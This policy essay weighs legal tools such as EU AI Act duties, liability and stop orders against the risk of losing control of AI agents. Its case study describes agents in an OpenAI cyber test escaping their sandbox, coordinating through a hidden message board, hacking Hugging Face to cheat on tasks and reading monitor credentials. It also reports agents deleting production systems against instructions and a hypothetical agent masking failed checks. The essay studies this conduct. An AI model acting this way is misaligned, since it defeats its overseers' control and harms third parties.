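# Legal and institutional tools for governing AI systems in use, and how they bear on loss of control

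## Governing systems in use and preventing loss of control

Governments, courts, auditors and insurers have tools for governing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people already use. They license and inspect products, order them off the market, require companies to publish information, and make someone pay when a product does harm. Preventing loss of control means ensuring that no AI system acts beyond the control of the people responsible for it, and engineers at the companies that build the most capable AI do most of this work. The two jobs involve many of the same companies and often the same software, but a tool that works well for one may do little for the other.

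### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is a network made up of a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the product or agent built around a model, with its tools, permissions and safeguards. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human supervision, for example by browsing the web, running code or passing work to other agents. The distinction between model and system matters because thousands of systems can use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an agent with access to cloud computing, which has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources for itself.

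Deployment means making a model or system available for real use. It is external when customers or the public use it, and internal when only the company that built it does, for instance in its own research. The legal meaning of deployment is narrower. A developer builds the model or system, and a deployer, such as a bank, hospital or employer, uses it in its own work. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models.

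The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, uses "provider" where engineers would say "developer", though the two terms do not mean quite the same thing. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A supermarket that hires a contractor to build a chatbot and puts its own brand on it is therefore a provider. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.

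### Grades of loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developer and operators intend and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Published definitions vary a good deal. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook for model developers, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, it is enough that a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

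*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference between definitions matters. A coding agent once wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was arguably loss of control under the Code's definition, but not under the International Report's, because people easily regained control. A lawmaker using one definition and an engineer using the other will misunderstand each other.

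Their remedy is to sort the events into three grades. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a monetary cost. They used that cost as a proxy for severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain fairly easily, with losses of up to about $1.4 billion. That limit is the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 that fits this category. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild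 the live environment as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

*Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and some sacrifice. *Strict loss of control* covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The grades are more useful than the arithmetic behind them. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they entered the same cost estimate on both axes, and their graph cannot show an event that is mild but unstoppable, or severe but brief. They also warn that the boundaries are not exact. Still, the least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, and four end in extinction, which shows that the literature has concentrated on events far larger than the Amazon outage.

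Experts disagree about how likely the upper grades are. Some of those surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible but recommends continued monitoring, partly because better measurement protects against both overreaction and inaction.

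The preconditions for loss of control are less disputed. The International Report names three: a system has the abilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it can do damage. The third depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it is permitted to do. Rules can affect this condition most directly because people decide those things.

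### Technical control work

Technical control work, the engineering meant to prevent loss of control, has four main parts. In alignment training, developers adjust a model to behave as they intend, mostly by having people rate its outputs and reinforcing the ones they prefer. In testing, evaluators look for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception or resistance to shutdown. In monitoring, people or other AI systems watch what a running system does, and may read its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. In containment, engineers run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and limit its internet access and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds weaknesses in all four. Training for human approval can produce flattery or deception. Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A model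 trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead its monitors. A tight sandbox prevents some useful work as well as harm. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, hoping that if one fails, another will hold.

### The legal and institutional tools

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failure. They use "oversight" for governance and for anything done afterwards to detect a failure, repair it, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. Legal tools fall under oversight. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. For example, if a tester finds a flaw, an engineer must still fix it to prevent the failure.

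Some of the tools apply before any harm has occurred:

- Disclosure duties: a developer must publish, or hand to an authority, information about its models, tests and safety plans.
- Licences: a company needs permission before it may release or operate a system.
- Audits: an independent party examines a company or system against stated criteria.

Others apply once something has happened:

- Incident reports: a company must notify an authority of certain kinds of event.
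- Stop orders: an authority makes a company correct, suspend or withdraw a system.
- Liability: a court makes a company pay for harm it caused.
- Insurance: an insurer takes over that cost in return for a premium, and may attach conditions.

This classification is rough, because insurers set premiums before anything goes wrong and some authorities can intervene based on a well-founded concern alone.

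Most of the AI Act's rules that bear on loss of control or everyday harm fall into two sets. The first covers high-risk systems, which the Act classifies by use, such as hiring, education, law enforcement, access to essential services, and safety components in regulated products. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they apply to uses like hiring and education from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The second set covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act classifies by capability. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but a developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations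 for general purpose AI models* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Both sets cover a hiring tool built on a very large model, the first applying to the tool and the second to the model inside it.

### A hiring screener and an escaped agent

Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applications, and the system marks down qualified women, perhaps because its model learned from years of hiring decisions that favoured men. Each woman who loses an interview sees only her own rejection. Someone would have to compare the results for men and women across hundreds of applications to see the pattern, and the employer and the vendor hold the records needed to do this. The harm is easy to stop, because the employer can switch the system off immediately and have people read the applications.

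Nearly every tool applies to some extent to a hiring screener that discriminates. An auditor can find the pattern, an authority can order the vendor to correct or withdraw the product, and a court can compensate the applicants. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and its definition of "serious incident" includes breaches of Union law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a screener would probably count as one. The main gap is that the high-risk duties do not bind anyone until December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on older anti-discrimination law.

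A contrasting case actually occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to have no internet access gained it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of the activity.

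Hugging Face bore the direct harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. For everyone else the event was a near miss, which did little harm but showed that much more was possible. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse.

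No one had all the facts while the intrusion was under way. Hugging Face detected it within days and used its own AI agents to review more than 17,000 logged events, but when it disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was involved. OpenAI had the records that would have identified the model. Its security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and it connected the alert to the intrusion a day later. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those observations meant, and testing resumed.

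Hugging Face could close the security holes and rebuild the affected machines, but only OpenAI could halt the agents. It began doing so on the day of its alert.

The tools fit this case badly. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and could try to recover its costs in court. But nobody was selling the model, so a requirement to get a licence before selling it would not have applied, and an order to withdraw it from the market would have had no effect.

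Whether this was loss of control again depends on the definition. Booth reports that observers called it the first real-world instance. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at its task. Woodward is right about the motive, but the motive does not settle whether control was lost. The agents were acting outside what OpenAI intended, and for eight days the people who could have stopped them did not know this was happening. The event still ranks as a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, because OpenAI contained it and nothing in either company's account points to losses near $1.4 billion. It nonetheless makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. In February, the report described attempts by models to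 undermine oversight as rudimentary, confined to laboratory settings and usually detected.

### Three ways a legal tool can affect technical work

A statute cannot itself confine an AI agent to a sandbox. If Manheim and Homewood are right that oversight prevents failures only through control, a legal tool reduces the risk of loss of control only to the extent that it changes what developers and their engineers do. It can do this by requiring evidence, changing the consequences of carelessness, or giving someone outside the company authority to stop a system. A tool that does none of these may still be well worth having for the sake of the rejected applicants, but it does not change the risk of loss of control.

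Demanding evidence means requiring a company to produce test results, monitoring records or accounts of near misses that it would otherwise not collect or not disclose. Such a demand might have brought OpenAI's late-May observation to light. The weakness of this tool is that the evidence can be misleading even when the company reports it completely and honestly, for example if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

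Damages, fines and insurance premiums make carelessness more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and that competition can push companies to cut back on safeguards that take time or money. A developer that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to spend another two weeks on its sandbox. This works only if the injured party can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have named a defendant. No company could pay for harm near the top of the scale.

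Outside authority matters because a company in the middle of an expensive project is not the best judge of when to halt it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, even if no harm has yet occurred. But an authority can only act on what it knows. Bollinger and colleagues find that safety work still concentrates on laboratory tests before release, with far less attention to how systems behave in use, and that the cloud companies best placed to notice a stray agent are not looking for one. In July 2026, a regulator with full power to halt OpenAI's tests would have needed to hear about them by the 11th, eight days before OpenAI's own security alert.

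## How far the two tasks differ

Experts sometimes put both kinds of failure in one category. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* reproduces a classification in which "malfunctions" include products that fail in the wrong setting, bias and discrimination, and loss of control over autonomous systems. This is a fair description, since in each case software does something its makers did not want. But it gives a regulator little help in choosing a tool, because product failures and loss of control differ on at least five points.

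| | Ordinary harm from a system in use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Frequent, and countable across many cases | Rare, and irreversible at the top of the scale |
| The evidence | Decisions, complaints, accidents | Tests, near misses, forecasts |
| The moment to act | After release, once a pattern shows | Often before release, during training or testing |
| Who holds the knowledge | Deployers, their vendors and the people affected | Mostly the developer |
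| Repair | Usually possible: switch off, correct, compensate | Possible after a deviation, impossible after extinction |

### Where the contrast holds and where it slips

The two tasks differ most in the evidence available. An insurer can price a car policy because many similar drivers have had accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no such record for an AI catastrophe, and no precise model of one, so forecasts are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They compare the problem to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' uncertainty, which further observation removed. Narayanan and Kapoor take the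 same view of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They argue that the true risk may be zero and that research can help to find out.

Ordinary harms can be counted only if someone records them. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds have affected their users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover.

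The two tasks differ in timing. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to safety. Engineers who assess a self-driving car look "downstream", at road layout, speed limits and weather, while people who work on the safety of frontier models look "upstream", at properties not tied to a particular application, such as an ability to evade human control. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds the same division between the AI Act's two sets of rules. The model inside a hiring tool may pose a systemic risk as early as training, as it acquires abilities that could enable deception, before any employer has bought the tool.

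The row on knowledge is the least secure. Developers know most about a model's training and test results, but they may not know what counts as damage in a particular workplace. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that a laboratory assigns to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by adding numerical damping, loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check. Any of these would complete the task but might hide the sign that something was physically wrong. A developer watching from outside would see only that the job had finished, and it would take a physicist to recognize that the agent had ruined the experiment. The deployer therefore has some of the knowledge needed for control.

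DeBardeleben also argues that how far a system should be trusted depends on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo, which is a better dividing line than the subject of the harm. An agent with credentials to alter simulations and submit new ones needs many more checks than a program that only reads and summarises logs. By that measure, some ordinary products, such as self-driving cars, belong with the dangerous agents because they can kill people, and no court can reverse a death.

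The two tasks are alike in one respect. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution influences a bank clerk before she acts, but not an AI hiring screener or an escaped AI agent, because neither has a career to lose. DeBardeleben writes that liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless it has already changed the company's precautions.

### Rules on uses

The best-known argument for attaching rules to uses starts with phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, observe that a phishing email is a regular email made malicious by its attachment or the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to either. To avoid ever helping a phisher, a model would have to refuse to write emails, including marketing emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the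 message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a safety question about a model without specifying a setting. They thought policymakers had rather arbitrarily chosen 10²⁶ training operations as a danger threshold.

That essay was mainly about misuse, and its authors said the argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. A year later they extended it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which places the primary defences against misaligned systems downstream as well and endorses regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. The extension rests on the claim that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well in less critical jobs. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would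 shut it down and redesign it rather than give it more important work.

The history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and market success is causal, though four companies are a small sample. Their argument is not a case for leaving AI unregulated. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, it does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

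Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, objected early on that the claim was too broad. In Cullen (2024), *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, he wrote that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. One reason, given in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2*, is that the danger of a generic ability, such as writing fluent text, depends on its use, while a few abilities, such as deceiving users to achieve a goal, are probably dangerous in themselves.

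The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the argument more than either of these. According to the argument from adoption, people should catch a badly behaved system during trials, before it can do harm, but OpenAI's agents caused harm while they were still in a trial.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. But they keep much of their earlier view. They see the incidents primarily as security failures, say that known control methods would have prevented the one at Hugging Face, and expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment.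 They also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, which fits their expectation that AI's dangers will grow continuously and give warning.

That last inference is weak, since nobody can count the incidents that agents hid well. The authors' concession also changes their position more than they suggest. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Such standards would cover how a company builds and tests its models, which differs considerably from regulating use. The original point about phishing still holds, because the July intrusion was not misuse by a customer.

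### Rules that reach development

The opposing view is slightly older. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposed policies failed to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. A few months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including O'Keefe, gave the argument its standard form in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly as developers train more powerful models, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities spread through theft, imitation or open release. A regulator who waits for harmful uses may therefore find that thousands of people already have the capability. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting to help governments anticipate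 new developments, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

Supporters of this view generally want rules on use as well. A Lawfare article from around the same time makes the comparison with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and further rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

More recent versions put greater weight on uncertainty. *Radical Optionality* starts from the premise that there is a real chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It proposes that governments build the capacity to act across a broad range of outcomes, and argues that delay has its own risks, even though uncertainty makes waiting tempting. Building capacity is easier to defend than a fixed list of restrictions, since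 a government that has hired competent inspectors has lost little if the catastrophe never comes.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly dispute the third claim in *Frontier AI Regulation*, about spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that limits on nuclear weapons can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no such bottleneck. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To hold a capability back, a government would have to restrict open models, then ordinary paid access, and then keep tightening as the technology advanced. A discovery that made training cheap could undo the effort. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through payments to people who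 report software flaws, security testing for hospitals and schools, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

A delay of even a few months can matter a great deal to a hospital with unpatched servers, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. More importantly for loss of control, their objection is to keeping capabilities out of other people's hands. A developer can have a duty to contain its own agents during a test even if others have the same capability. Open models do limit what such a duty can achieve, because a rule that binds a few large companies will not stop someone else from carelessly running a comparable model months later.

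Some tools divide the two camps because they reduce the risk that one camp worries about and increase the risk that worries the other. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. But it would also concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one model would expose everyone who relied on it. Open release lets more people use AI for defence but makes an uncontrollable system harder to stop. They doubt that compromise will work here. Transparency, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers require no compromise because they help on either view. Even so, in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could point to no concrete US federal action on transparency or auditing.

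Which side is right about the divisive tools depends largely on whether progress will make a sudden jump. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. This is compatible with the view of Narayanan (2026), who says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to look for such a jump by regularly giving agents open-ended research to do. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so these rejections are weak evidence of how agents will perform even a year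 later.

Researchers who study the present harms of AI and those who worry about catastrophe have an older dispute, partly about whose tools get built. After the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, warned in an opinion piece that policy had taken a wrong turn towards "safety washing", and blamed faulty assumptions behind the "frontier model" agenda. Sinha (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writing that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy conversation that September, and that talk of superintelligent machines misdirects public concern. The EU's timetable fits this account, since the duties for the largest models took effect first and those for hiring systems are still to come. But the timetable alone does not show that concern about the largest models delayed the duties for hiring systems.

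### Losing control a little at a time

Both camps mostly imagine people losing control of a particular system at a particular moment. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such catastrophes "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones, in which AI gradually adds vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political institutions. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, likewise treats loss of control as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle. It advises analysts to look beyond a single deployment to the systems around it.

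*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, markets and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and face less pressure to respond to what they want. People can normally use influence in one area to correct another, for example by voting for a government that restrains an industry. If their influence declines everywhere at once, they lose this means of correction too. All of this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or escaping, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

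If this is right, people lose control through ordinary deployments, and the two tasks overlap, but only in their causes. Suppose an employer replaces its recruiters with a screener that works well and does not discriminate, its competitors follow, and after some years nobody in the industry knows how to hire without one. Every screener has done what its operator intended and could be switched off at any time, so no loss of control has occurred in the sense that applied to the escaped agents. But people have lost their collective say in how the industry chooses its workers, and most of the legal tools don't apply, because there is no incident to report, no defective product to withdraw and no injured applicant with a claim.

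Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the worry. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and a declining free press are far more important than the catastrophic scenarios, but they think such damage is unlikely to be existential. They also predict that companies will keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They expect more human work to consist of specifying tasks and supervising machines. Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi also doubt the end point, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence offers no promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

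The prediction about business applies to AI that makes expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that does its job well, because the better it performs, the less commercial reason businesses have to keep a person involved. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to granting this when they call end-to-end automation "an ever-present temptation", though they expect the added safety risks to discourage it.

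Measurement is a harder problem for the gradual argument. If every deployment is a small step towards disempowerment, a regulator has no basis for treating one differently from another. To distinguish between deployments, it would help to measure how often human reviewers overturn a system's decisions, whether an organisation could still function for a week without the system, and how quickly AI is spreading into consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to track the last of these. Frontier developers could not supply most of these figures, so a regulator would have to get them from the banks, hospitals and employers that rules on use already cover.

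## What the law counts as deployment

An authority can inspect a company, fine it or halt its work only if some law already applies to what the company is doing. Product laws usually begin to apply when someone sells or supplies the product, but AI developers often use a model for months before any customer sees it. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Before release, a model may write the company's code, help to train its successor, or undergo tests meant to bring out its most dangerous abilities. If the law applies only from release, authorities cannot use licences, audits or stop orders to control any of this work.

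California's law on frontier developers expressly covers the risks of internal use. The EU's AI Act has no such provision, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions and exemptions whether it applies to internal use.

### When the AI Act begins to apply

A developer comes under the Act when it places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or when it puts a system into service. Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use and for the purpose the developer intended, either to a deployer or for the developer's "own use in the Union". The Act also covers deployers in the EU, as well as developers and deployers elsewhere if someone in the EU uses their system's output.

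A general-purpose model comes under the Act only when its developer places it on the market. Putting into service brings only systems under the Act. The difference matters for loss of control because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models.

Two exemptions narrow this scope. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

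These rules are clear for ordinary products. If a vendor tests a hiring screener on old applications, the Act does not apply until the vendor sells the screener in the EU. An employer that builds its own screener and uses it to rank real applicants has put a system into service, even though nobody sold anything. The rules are harder to apply when one company builds, tests and uses a general-purpose model entirely in-house.

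### Four routes to covering internal use

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment. The most direct relies on the words "own use". A developer that gives its staff an internal coding agent has supplied a system for its own use, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are outsiders. But the use must take place "in the Union", and Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will interpret this. A developer probably meets the condition if its engineers use the agent in a Dublin office, but probably not if they all work in San Francisco.

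A bolder reading treats internal use as placing on the market. A commercial activity need not involve a sale. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules refers to a "business related context", and a 2023 regulation on another subject counts use in a company's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. This reading has the advantage of covering models as well as systems. But few people would say that a company had put something on the market by using it internally, and Pistillo also doubts it. The reading would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and lawmakers presumably had a reason for using two terms.

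A company can also come under the Act as a deployer, defined as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The definition does not exclude internal use at work, so a natural reading is that a US developer's staff in Paris could qualify when they use an agent built in California. This matters little here, because the duties on systemic risk apply to the developer of a model and not to a company that is only a deployer.

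The last way the Act could apply is if a system's output is used in the EU. This would happen if a US company ran a research agent in the United States and sent the results to engineers in the EU, who used them in their work. The practical objection is that a company could avoid the Act by keeping the results in the United States. This route also wouldn't cover an agent that did dangerous things in a test but produced no output that anyone in the EU used.

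The triggers of own use, deployment and output all concern systems, so Pistillo still has to explain how the duties on models would apply. Pistillo's explanation relies on Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the Act's purpose. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do very little on its own, so a developer that wants useful work from it will usually connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a weak, specialised model in an internal tool but not the company's most capable model.

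The argument is ingenious, but it relies heavily on a recital. Pistillo elsewhere rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the research exemption, because under EU case law a recital cannot override an article. A developer could object that Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 also overrides an article, this time to extend the Act to models that nobody has put on the market. Pistillo's best answer would be that Recital 97 explains an article without contradicting it.

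The same recital contains a more serious problem, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. It exempts a company from the duties on models when the company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This is the closest the Act comes to directly addressing internal deployment, and it supports both sides. It implies that the duties cover some internal use, such as an agent maintaining software that customers pay for, but probably not a model that a handful of researchers use for experiments.

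### How wide the research exemption is

Even if internal deployment brings a model within the Act, a developer might still claim the exemption in Article 2(6) by arguing that the model serves only science. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, and the wording supports that reading, because a model must have been built specifically for scientific research and have no other purpose. Recital 25 keeps any other system used for research within the Act, and it exempts product-oriented research only until the developer puts the system into service or releases it.

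The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at developing a product. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The nearest equivalent in AI would be deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Work to make a company's training process more efficient would be product research.

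The comparison works better for purpose than for scale. Pistillo admits that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but pure science. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development, which gives developers an argument for a wider exemption. Purpose can be unclear, because a new learning method that begins as pure research may end up in a company's next product. But a general-purpose model that a company uses to improve its own products would have difficulty meeting a test that allows only one purpose.

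Article 2(8) is the wider exemption for a frontier developer because it does not require the work to be scientific. It covers only the period before deployment, so if internal deployment counts as putting a system into service, the exemption ends when staff start using the system. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers all of a model's training. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, places initial training and later fine-tuning outside the Act without that reservation.

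### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions for two months before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the first known attempt came on 8 May. An agent in training had received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to complete the task and tried, without success, to reach the internet through a shared internal service. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes there and began writing their own, using the service as a message board.

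By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed. A month later agents took administrator control of the shared service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the service failed. Security staff then found evidence that someone had taken control of it. They closed the holes they knew about and withdrew the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

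ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and several concluded that Hugging Face might have them.

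They got in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, combined with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at another company, as staging posts.

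The agents gained nothing from it. Most of those working on the tasks had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). These included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert on 19 July. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. The company acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

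Two models took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the legal argument depends on the difference between them. The main one was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, for internal research. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Agents running on Sol played a smaller part in the attack. One repeated a technique that the research model had used and ran code on another Hugging Face server. Another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

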